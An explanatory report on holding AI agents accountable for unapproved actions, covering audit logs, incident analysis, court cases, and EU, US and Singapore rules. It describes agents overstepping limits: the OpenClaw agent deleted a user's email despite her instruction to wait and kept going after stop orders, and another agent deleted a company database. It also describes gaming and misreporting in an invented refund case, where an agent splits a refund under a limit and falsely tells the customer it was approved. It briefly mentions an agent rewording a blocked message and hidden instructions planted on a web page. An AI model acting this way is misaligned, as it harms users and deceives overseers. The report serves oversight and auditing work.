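# Accountability for Unapproved Actions by AI Agents: Audit Trails, Incident Reviews and Release Controls

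## Unapproved actions and who answers for them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software as well as by producing text. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give research reports, online purchases and software development as typical tasks. Most current agents consist of a language model and the ordinary program code around it, called scaffolding. The model only writes text. When it writes a request in an agreed format, such as "issue refund, $40", the scaffolding passes the request to outside software, which carries it out and returns a result to the model. Each of these requests is called a tool call. Tools can include browsers, payment systems and bank accounts.

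If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund amount, a person still has to act on the answer before any money moves, but an agent with a payment tool can send the refund itself. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company then has to find out what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. The text of the conversation, which is usually enough to judge a chatbot, is only part of the evidence here, because the rest is in the customer database, the mail system and whatever approval step lay between them.

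An action is approved when a person or rule with the authority to allow it does so. A company can give approval in advance, such as for refunds up to a set amount, or case by case. In software, the approval step comes after the model requests a tool call and before the tool runs. At this step, Aegis, a program that Nian and colleagues helped build and use as their example, inspects each call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer.

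An unapproved action is one that no authorized person or rule had permitted, whether or not the software allowed it. Technical permission is separate from approval and covers whatever the agent's account can do. Companies often give an account more access than the task needs, and Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among the conditions that can lead to incidents.

### Four kinds of unapproved action

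Some actions fall outside the agent's technical permissions. Suppose a company's access controls let a bookkeeping agent read the supplier list but not edit it. The agent bypasses these controls by logging in with an administrator's password it found in a shared folder, then changes a supplier's bank details.

Other actions are within an agent's permissions but violate its instructions. For example, a marketing agent that needs the "send" function for newsletters might use it to mail a discount offer to former customers, even though staff told it not to contact them. The mail system cannot distinguish that mailing from a newsletter. This category also includes an agent that reads a malicious web page and follows purchase instructions hidden in it, if the agent's account was able to buy things.

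*AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes a coding agent that deleted the database of PocketOS, a car rental software company, in nine seconds. Afterwards the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. The rule as quoted was about git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so people could disagree about whether it covered a database, as they can with other instructions written in prose.

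Approval can also come from someone without the authority to give it. For example, a contracts agent might ask a sales representative to approve a 30% discount. The representative agrees and the log records the approval, but under company policy only the regional director can approve discounts above 15%.

In the remaining kind, the approver has the authority but decides on false or incomplete information. An agent asks the finance manager to approve a $9,000 payment to "an existing supplier" and leaves out that the supplier's bank account changed the day before. The manager approved a routine payment, and a different sort of payment went out. Nian and colleagues give a subtler version. Their email agent first tries to send another message, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the message, and a human approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the approved email cannot tell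 whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way past the check. (The human approver may have been in the same position.)

The parties may dispute the facts needed to sort a real event into one of these kinds. ICAEW recounts a Financial Times report that an engineer let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant, try to resolve a problem without the required permissions, which disrupted a cost-analysis system for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the issue came from a misconfigured role, meaning an account with the wrong access settings, and that any tool or manual action could have caused it. The newspaper's version raises the question of what the engineer was entitled to allow, while in Amazon's version the action was within the agent's technical permissions and the settings need fixing.

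None of this covers an approved action that turned out badly. Suppose a purchasing manager with full authority and accurate sales figures approves an agent's order for 2,000 umbrellas, and the summer is dry. The company may want to review how it forecasts demand, but nobody exceeded their authority or misled the manager. An unapproved action can also be harmless, as when an agent pays a refund that nobody approved to a customer who was owed the money. Ezell and colleagues define an incident as an event involving an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. That definition is sensible for collecting incident reports, but it would exclude the harmless refund, and the gap in the controls that allowed it might later allow a harmful one.

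### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it is met when someone examining a case can establish whether the system followed policy and who must answer for any breach. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and makes available enough trustworthy evidence to establish both. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what the system did, comparing it with policy and assigning responsibility.

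In their scheme, checking an action against a rule can have three results: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. The third result is the reason for treating auditability as a separate property. For example, suppose a rule requires prior approval for a certain type of tool. If the system never records approvals, no one can check the rule from the log, even if it contains millions of tool calls.

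Nian and colleagues' main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is partly true by definition, since they define accountability as something an auditor establishes from evidence. Their definition leaves aside legal responsibility, which can fall on a company whether or not anyone has reconstructed the event. Their empirical claim that today's agents mostly lack the evidence an auditor would need has weaker support. They acknowledge that their measurements come from their own tools, cover only open-source projects and do not include one complete audit of a deployed system.

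Monitoring is related but has a different purpose, which is to let an operator notice trouble and step in while the system is running. A monitoring screen might show that the email tool ran at 14:02 and succeeded, but not who approved the email, for whom the agent was acting, or whether anyone has edited the entry since. Nian and colleagues make a similar point about software that blocks forbidden actions. Blocking reduces harm at the time, but somebody may later have to explain why the software blocked one action and allowed another, or say who overrode it.

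A company without such evidence can easily avoid responsibility. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a talk by Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California. She used "accountability laundering" to describe what companies do when they answer a complaint by saying that they don't know and that "the algorithm did it". Crawford wanted an end-to-end audit that would show what went wrong and who was responsible. An accident with one person's email prompted her remarks.

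### The OpenClaw email deletion

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), its developer released it in November 2025 and designed it to act on the user's behalf without waiting for a prompt. It is most useful when it can access everything, including the user's inbox, calendar, files and chat programs. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had been using it for weeks to sort a small test inbox she called her "toy inbox."

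In February 2026, Meta's AI alignment director gave the OpenClaw agent access to a real inbox. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the inbox held her personal email and that the agent was already archiving old mail in her other accounts. According to her posts, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she asked the agent to check this inbox too and "suggest what you would archive or delete", but "don't action until I tell you to."

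The agent began to delete. Willison also transcribes her screenshot of the chat, in which the agent's commands appear between her messages. One command, which the agent had labelled the "nuclear option", was to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a keep list. Another comment in its code read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 PM Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands kept coming. She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed all its processes there. (ICAEW has her switching the computer off, which is not what she wrote.)

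How much email Yue lost is less clear than the headlines suggest. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the exchange that followed. Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction to wait. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," and then wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". The figure of hundreds therefore comes from the agent's own apology and includes archived messages as well as trashed ones. The entry on the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page makes a weaker claim, that the agent attempted to delete emails.

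Yue attributed the event to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold both the conversation and everything the agent reads. When the window fills up, the agent replaces older messages with a summary and continues from that. Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary lost her original instruction. The instruction had existed only in the chat. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenClaw also keeps a memory file whose contents survive compaction. The agent added the rule to that file after the event.

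Later experiments make her explanation plausible. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran seven models through 1,323 test episodes with standing rules in the context. The models broke no rules while the rules were visible. After compaction they broke them in 30% of episodes, but the rate stayed at zero when the rule survived into the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports the same type of failure and includes an inbox experiment. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. It also found that scores on standard tests barely changed, because an agent in a test can usually re-read its files to recover what it lost. A user's instruction to "wait for me" may exist only in the conversation, where the agent can't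 recover it by re-reading files.

That still doesn't settle what happened in Yue's inbox. In Chen's episodes, the models broke a dropped rule 38% of the time, so most runs without the rule still stayed within it. A lost instruction would explain why nothing stopped the agent, but not why it went from suggesting to deleting. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply to a user who suspected other instructions. She had already removed every "be proactive" line she could find from the agent's configuration files, and wrote, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet."

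The agent's statement that it remembered the rule is weak evidence either way. Yue had just repeated the rule in her question, so the model could have agreed with her even if the rule was not in its context while it was deleting. The summary would be much better evidence. OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction*, in a version later than the incident, states that the program saves each summary in the session transcript and keeps the full conversation on disk. If the February version did the same, a reader of the transcript could check whether the summary kept the instruction.

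The reason the stop messages failed is also uncertain. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the plain word "stop". Her three orders may have failed because none of them was that word alone, but this is a guess from their wording.

By the definitions above, the deletion was within the agent's permissions but against instructions. This holds even if the instruction had dropped out of the model's context, because nobody had permitted the deletion at any point. Ahmed asks whether the user, the developer or the lack of regulation is responsible. The AI Incident Database lists Yue as both the deployer and a person harmed, and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, as the developer. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". It helped that she had given the instruction, run the agent, watched it fail and borne the loss herself. In a company, these roles usually fall to different people,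 and perhaps nobody is watching the agent.

### The refund case

In an invented example, a retailer's agent handles 20,000 refunds a month. It may refund up to $100 per order on its own but needs a shift lead's approval for more. A customer claims $480 on a single order. The agent issues five refunds of $96 without asking anyone and emails the customer that the refund was approved.

The payment software checked each refund separately against the $100 limit and approved it, but the retailer's rule applies that limit to the total refunded on an order. Refunds on this order totaled $480, $380 over the limit. They were therefore within the agent's technical permissions but against its instructions. The first $96 payment would have been allowed by itself. The second brought the total to $192 and broke the rule, as did every payment after it. If the agent had decided to pay $480 before it began,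 the first payment counts as a violation too.

The email is a separate action with its own fault. The agent may well have had standing approval to write to customers, but it wrote that a shift lead had given approval when none had. A colleague who later opens the correspondence will read that false statement.

Small changes to the story would move it to another category, with the same $480 leaving the account:

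- The agent logs in with a shift lead's password and pays the sum in one go. That is outside its technical permissions.
- A sales assistant, who has no say over refunds, tells the agent to go ahead. Someone without authority has approved it.
- A shift lead approves what the agent describes as a single $96 refund, and the agent treats this as covering all five. The approval rests on incomplete information.
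- A shift lead approves the full $480 for a parcel that really is missing, and the parcel turns up a week later. The action was approved and turned out badly.

The people who might have to answer also differ. In the original version, the shift lead never had a decision to make. The engineer who wrote the check may have applied it to payments because nobody mentioned orders, and the manager who deployed the agent may have assumed that the check did what the policy required. The company that built the model doesn't know about the policy. The retailer's monitoring screen, which covers about 670 refunds a day, correctly shows five successful payments, each under the limit. To find the problem, someone has to connect the five payments to one order and then notice that the approval is missing.

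## Who asks for records, and what they can require

Suppose the retailer in the refund case discovers the five payments and asks the customer to return $380. The customer refuses and forwards the agent's email, which describes the refund as approved. The dispute could go to a small-claims court or the customer's bank, and the retailer's auditors and insurer may also look into it. Some of these parties can order the retailer to produce records. Others cannot, but they can decide against the retailer or refuse to pay if it offers no evidence.

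### Courts and customers

The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided a similar dispute in 2024. When Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Another page on the site contradicted this, and Moffatt claimed the difference between the two fares. He had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him inaccurate information, and that he reasonably relied on the information and lost money (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

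Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. The chatbot was part of the website, so the airline was as responsible for its answers as for any static page. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected this too, because the airline did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

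Better records might have helped Air Canada defend itself against the negligence claim. Sookman suggests that the airline could have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, then argued that it had not been careless even though the answer was wrong. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, and Sookman regrets that the decision says so little about why.

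The case is weaker authority on AI than its fame suggests. Sookman later added an update citing a report that the chatbot did not use AI at all. The principle also dates back to at least 1972, when a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had produced. A customer can therefore rely on it against a company with an agent without waiting for any new law on AI. The retailer in the refund case would have trouble disowning the email. Whether the customer may keep the full $480 is a separate question about mistaken payments, and there the retailer would want to prove that its $100 rule existed and that no shift lead had waived it.

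California has banned one defense in lawsuits alleging that AI caused harm. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

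The rule against arguing that an AI agent acted on its own is narrow, because a defendant can still raise any other defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can still argue that someone else was partly at fault. For example, if a freight company's agent redirects a shipment of vaccines to the wrong warehouse and they spoil there, the company cannot argue that the agent did it on its own. It can argue that the vaccines had already spoiled before the agent redirected them, that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that the customer's staff had entered the wrong address. To support these arguments, it would need temperature readings, test results for the agent, and the address as the agent received it.

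AB 316 makes logs more valuable, although it doesn't require anyone to keep them. The defenses it leaves available need much more evidence than the one it removes.

The section does not shift the burden of proof, so the owner of the vaccines must still connect the loss to the agent. If the freight company logged nothing, the owner may be unable to show that the agent, rather than a dispatcher, changed the destination. A missing record can therefore also protect the company that failed to keep it, at least until a court treats that failure as careless in itself.

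### Europe's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but its logging rules cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and identifying people remotely by their faces. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. Agents that issue refunds, sort email or write code would normally fall outside both lists.

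The EU AI Act would cover an agent that screens job applications. If a hospital group rents one from a software vendor, the vendor is the provider and the hospital group is the deployer. The provider has to build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring during use.

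Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified the results. For other systems, it does not mention approvals. The vendor might therefore comply with a log that records every rejection but not whether a recruiter agreed to it. By Nian and colleagues' test, such a system would not be auditable for a rule that required a recruiter's approval. A regulator could argue that a rejection without approval is the type of risk the log should help people identify. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on this part of the Act, and they could settle whether such a log complies.

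Both companies must also keep the logs. Article 26 of the 2024 Act requires the hospital group, as a deployer, to keep those under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists further duties for deployers, who must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents and cooperate with the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

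Six months may be too short for some disputes. A nurse who learns of her rejection in month eight may find that both companies have deleted the logs. Whether they were allowed to would depend on what period was "appropriate" for recruitment. The companies must keep only the logs "under their control", so if the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital group may hold little beyond a list of results.

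None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2, 2028 for Annex I products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the original date was August 2, 2026, and the Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026.

Systems already in service when the rules begin are also exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the hospital group is private and starts using its agent in November 2027, it could go without the required logs indefinitely, as long as the design does not change significantly. That condition may be hard to meet with an agent, because vendors often replace the underlying model. The exemption does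 not specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

The Omnibus also gives powers to the AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body, over the systems it supervises directly. The office can order a company to provide access to its system, explain the system, and keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance. If a company refuses an inspection or a formal request for information, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can also lead to a fine. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, can obtain documents through the authorities that supervise the market, which may request them from the provider or deployer. The rejected nurses could complain to such a body. An order to retain data can stop a company from deleting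 its logs, but it cannot recover events that the system never recorded.

### Voluntary guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore has published guidance instead of a statute. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), collects good practice for organizations that deploy agents. It treats logging as one of an agent's core components, along with the model and its tools. It advises companies to define who is responsible for what, among their staff and between them and their vendors, and to require a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

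Version 1.5, published in May 2026, also recommends monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. If the retailer's shift leads approved 400 requests in a row at three seconds each, a record of the approvals alone would give little sign of whether anyone had considered them. The framework is voluntary and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still deciding what to recommend. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST's cybersecurity center, which builds example systems from existing standards and commercial products for companies to copy. NIST (2026) requested comments on how companies identify, authorize and audit agents, and how they achieve non-repudiation,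 which means having evidence strong enough that whoever took or authorized an action cannot credibly deny it later.

According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would study how to trace an action to the agent's own identity and then to the human who delegated authority to it. In the refund case, that would mean tracing the payments to the agent, and then to whoever authorized it to refund up to $100 per order. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November 10, 2026, conference talk on NIST's next steps. Galluzzo is one of the paper's four authors. Anything that follows from the project would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

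A wider group of researchers has made similar recommendations. The Singapore Consensus, led by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report lists auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents. The document is explicitly scientific rather than policy, and nobody is required to follow it.

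Voluntary guidance could still affect a lawsuit. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, citing reporting by Reuters, predicts that liability for agents will depend on whether a company took reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If so, the owner of the spoiled vaccines could cite IMDA's framework in court and ask why the freight company had not followed it. The company could answer that a framework for deployers in Singapore does not set the standard of care in California. Neither argument is obviously right, but a company that had followed the framework would not need to argue about whether it applied.

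### Disputed purchases

Disputes are harder to resolve when the agent belongs to the customer, because several companies hold parts of the evidence. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the customer's account, the agent company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction.

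The retailer accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, which is data that a website accepts as evidence of permission. The customer may have approved that access weeks earlier. The retailer never saw the instruction not to buy, which stayed with the agent company. As with the deletion of Yue's email, the agent had technical permission to act but went against its instructions. In this case, however, the permission and the instruction were in different companies' systems.

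A customer in this position would normally dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card. The bank has to decide whether the customer authorized the payment, and it can ask the retailer for evidence. An order from the right account with a valid token looks authorized. The agent company's log would contain evidence that the customer did not authorize it, but that company is neither the buyer nor the seller, and the bank may have no practical way to get the log. If the bank decides on the retailer's evidence alone, the customer will probably have to pay for the shirt.

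Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, supplies some of the missing evidence. Luitel reports that AP2 creates records that can show the limits the user approved and the information presented to each company involved. With such a record, the bank could see that the customer had approved a search but not a purchase.

This depends on someone translating the instruction correctly. If the agent company turned "find a shirt for less than $30, but do not buy it" into a spending limit of $30, and the customer approved that limit without reading it, the record would support the retailer. Luitel therefore wants the agent company to keep the customer's original words too, so that an investigator can compare them with the translated version.

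AP2 does not settle who bears the loss. A bank could have a complete set of AP2 records and still have no rule for dividing the $30 among the customer, the agent company and the retailer. The protocol also does not specify how long each company must keep its evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. A customer who notices the shirt on a statement three months later may ask for records that one of the companies has already deleted.

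Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate on July 21, 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for a user under documented and revocable authority to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority to an agent. Luitel objects that the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects one company's records with another's. NIST's current project does not address this either, because its first stage covers agents inside organizations and leaves out those that arrive from untrusted outside sources. A shopper's agent usually reaches a retailer from such a source.

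### Auditors and insurers

Financial auditors already have reason to ask about agents, because they test whether a company's controls over payments work. At the retailer, an auditor might select every refund above $100 and ask for the shift lead's approval of each. That selection would miss the five $96 refunds. An auditor who grouped refunds by order would find them, if the payment records include the order number. If the approvals for refunds above $100 were missing, the auditor could report that the control does not work, whatever the payment screen shows.

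The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to appoint independent experts and auditors for the systems it supervises. The AI Act provides for independent bodies that check certain high-risk systems against its requirements, and the Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that such a body may apply to assess. These checks cover whether a system has the required features, including logging. They would not normally involve reconstructing a particular event, such as the night the screening agent rejected 300 nurses.

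Between businesses, the right to see records usually has to come from a contract. The *Infosecurity Magazine* article advises companies to ask vendors for audit rights over any agent that accesses their systems or data, and a promise to cover losses. The hospital group would need an audit clause to see logs on the vendor's servers. Without one, it might have to tell a regulator that the logs exist but belong to the vendor.

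The same article recommends documenting who may approve a deployment, how staff should report unexpected behavior, and who is responsible for each agent. A court deciding whether the retailer had been careful would want the deployment record as well as the log of the five refunds, because the log would cover only what the agent did on one afternoon. The deployment record would show whether anyone had asked, months earlier, how the payment software applied the $100 limit.

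There is little evidence about what insurers require. The article warns that exclusions for "known risks" in some policies leave claims about AI uncovered, and it advises companies to check. It names no insurer that makes an audit trail a condition of cover. An insurer would still have reasons to ask for one. Before paying for a batch of split refunds, it would want to know whether the loss came from a software error, a dishonest customer or a limit the retailer had never enforced, since a policy may treat these differently. If the retailer could not tell, it might struggle to show that the policy covered the loss.

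### Surveys of missing records

Published surveys give only a rough idea of how many companies could answer these requests. *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (September 8, 2026), an article from the market research firm IDC, reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents and that 35% could not shut down a rogue agent. It gives no sample size, survey dates or question wording. IDC's director of content marketing wrote the article, which promotes a research service on this subject.

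Despite the title, neither figure measures audit trails. A company could be unable to stop an agent and still have a complete log of what it did. IDC also cites a 2026 industry survey in which most organizations could not verify what their agents do across business systems, although more than a third had already deployed agents in finance and accounting. This survey is more relevant to audit trails, but IDC does not name it or give the percentage behind "most".

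The *Infosecurity Magazine* article cites a survey by Splunk, which sells software for searching and analyzing logs and so benefits when security chiefs worry about evidence. The survey found that 78% of chief information security officers were concerned about personal liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. The article does not give the sample. The 22-point rise is large if the two surveys reached comparable people, but the question covers all security incidents, so the survey does not show how much of the increase comes from agents.

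These numbers make it plausible that many companies have poor control over their agents, but they do not show what share of companies lack an audit trail. A more direct survey would ask each company to pick one agent action from the previous month and produce the approval for it.

### Whether incidents created the demand

The rules that require records mostly came before the AI incidents, which suggests that incidents were not the main source of the demand for records. IDC, however, presents new legislation as a reaction to incidents. It describes trade press reports in 2026, which it had not verified, that one AI laboratory's agents had attacked another company's systems, and then a bill in Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $20 million a day.

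| Rule or document | Date | Status | Connection with the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | 2024, applying from December 2027 | Binding | Earlier |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | 2024 | Binding on the parties | Earlier |
| California AB 316 | October 2025 | Binding | Earlier |
| NIST concept paper | February 5, 2026 | Voluntary, draft | Earlier than the OpenClaw deletion |
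| IMDA framework, version 1.5 | May 2026 | Voluntary | Adds a case study on using OpenClaw |
| Singapore Consensus | July 2026 | Voluntary | Cites the growth of incidents |
| AI AGENT Act | July 2026 | Bill | Luitel mentions none |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 2026 | Bill | IDC presents it as a response |

The NIST paper and Yue's accident came close together, but the paper very probably came first, because the agent's deletion command in Yue's inbox had a cutoff date of February 15. IMDA's case study shows that OpenClaw had become important enough to need advice, but not that Yue's accident, or any other, was the reason.

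Every binding rule in the table predates the 2026 incidents, while the documents that refer to incidents are voluntary or not yet law. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms to adopt these methods, which is a reason to want more than guidance. AB 316 is one such incentive, but California enacted it before the incidents they discuss.

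The Omnibus is the strongest evidence against a simple link between harm from AI and record-keeping rules. The EU postponed its logging rules in the summer of 2026, when agents were already causing trouble. Its stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Harm did lead the EU to legislate quickly on another subject. The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, citing the spread of such systems since the Act was passed.

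Incidents may still increase the demand for records in ways that don't appear in legislation. A bank that lost money on a disputed purchase can ask for better evidence the next time, and a hospital group can insist on access to logs when it renews a contract. Neither has to publish the new terms. Moffatt's claim also began as an ordinary request for a refund on a fare, and the airline had to account for its chatbot as a result.

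## Deciding what to record about each action

The retailer in the refund case could store every word its agent reads and writes, but that record would be expensive to search and full of customers' personal data. The payment software's own log holds only the time, amount, card and result of each refund, which was too little to explain the $480. To decide what to keep between these extremes, the retailer can list what an investigator will need to establish, then record the data needed to establish it.

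*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) defines a claim about an agent as auditable once someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" can't be audited because it leaves all of these unspecified. The retailer might instead write: "In April, a shift lead approved the refunds on every order where the agent paid back more than $100, as refund policy version 3 requires." To check this, an auditor would add up the refunds on each order and look for an approval beside every total above $100. In writing out that check, the retailer would notice that its payment log lacks the order numbers the auditor needs to add up the refunds.

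### The fields for one action

An investigator will want to know what triggered the action, which could be a customer's message, a scheduled job or a request from another agent. A customer's message can show whether the customer manipulated the agent by writing "please send it in parts under $100", or whether the agent came up with the split itself after the customer only asked for $480.

The inputs are what the agent read before acting, such as the order details or a web page containing hidden instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says a log should capture the links between information and the actions it led to, and that these links take the most resources to record and search. A company can save space by storing each document once and putting only its digital fingerprint in the log. This is a short code that is computed from the document's content and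 changes if the content does.

The log needs the name of the tool called and its arguments, the values the model supplied, such as an amount and a card. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes separate fields for the action the model proposed and the command that actually ran. If the model's call specifies a $96 refund and a faulty conversion from dollars to cents turns it into $9,600, an engineer can see from the two fields that the model supplied the right amount. The result should come from the payment system, because the agent's own account may be wrong, as its email about an approved refund was.

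The log should also identify the version of the rule. If the retailer raises its limit to $150 in June, anyone reviewing an April refund in July has to apply the old limit. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends that every audit finding name the policy version for this reason. It is just as important to record the versions of the model and its prompt (the standing instructions the company gives it), since either could have changed the week before. A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the model version, the agent version and the policy version that authorized the call.

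An approval field records who decided, when, and what they saw. It is evidence that someone made a decision, but the approver may still have misunderstood what they were approving.

Companies can easily forget to log retries and blocked attempts, because nothing happened as a result of them. Suppose the refund agent had first requested $480 in one payment, the software had blocked it, and the five $96 payments had started a minute later. The split would then look like a way around the block, but if the log left out the blocked request, it could look like a misreading of the limit. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes writing one entry before each action, another after it, and one whenever an error occurs. If the program crashes halfway through a payment, the entry written beforehand will show a request with no result, so somebody will know to ask the bank whether the money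 moved.

These records take little space if the documents are stored elsewhere. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses 512 bytes per event as an illustration. At that size, if each of the retailer's 20,000 monthly refunds produced ten events, the log would grow by about 100 megabytes a month.

### Rules that nobody has written yet

A company may want to check old actions against a new rule. After the refund case, the retailer might forbid the agent to email any address the customer had not mentioned, then want to know how often it had already done so. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested whether short summaries would be enough for this in *Write Once, Check Many*. A language model wrote a factual summary of each of 900 stored agent runs without seeing any rules. In a separate step, the same model judged whether the agent had broken a given rule, seeing only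 the rule and the summary.

On all eight sets of rules, the model judged at least as well from the accounts as from the full runs, and it did significantly better on four. Checking eight rules with the accounts took about a fifth as much text processing as with the full runs, including the work of writing the accounts.

The accounts worked less well on rules like the retailer's. One pair of rules required the model to count orders or add up the amounts charged or refunded and compare the total with $100. On these rules, a larger model that read the full runs scored 0.08 higher than the accounts did, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The larger model's size may explain some of that gap. The accounts also failed when they left out who had taken each action. A company that expects to add things up later should therefore keep amounts, order numbers and actors in separate fields,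 even if it also keeps a prose summary.

### The five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, each corresponding to one part of a complete audit verdict. A system can fail on any one of them while doing well on the rest. The right-hand column gives invented examples of gaps the retailer might have.

| Dimension | What an auditor has to find out | How Nian and colleagues measure it | Possible gap in the refund case |
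|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of needed fields kept for each | The log has no order numbers |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances | Share of phases recorded; amount of activity in the missing ones | The log omits a refused $480 request |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | Share of rules the record can decide; delay before a violation shows | Nobody can test the limit per order |
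| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length recovered | The log names the agent's account but not who gave it authority |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Level of protection, from none to digitally signed; time needed to verify it | An employee could change an entry unnoticed |

A phase is a stretch of one kind of activity, such as waiting for approval or retrying after an error. Lifecycle coverage is hard to measure because an approval phase that never happened looks the same as one that nobody logged. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase but consider the problem unsolved.

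The dimensions depend on one another. If people can alter the record without detection, an auditor cannot trust what it contains about the other four. The auditor can check a rule only if the record covers the actions and phases the rule mentions. After finding a violation, the auditor must still determine responsibility for it separately.

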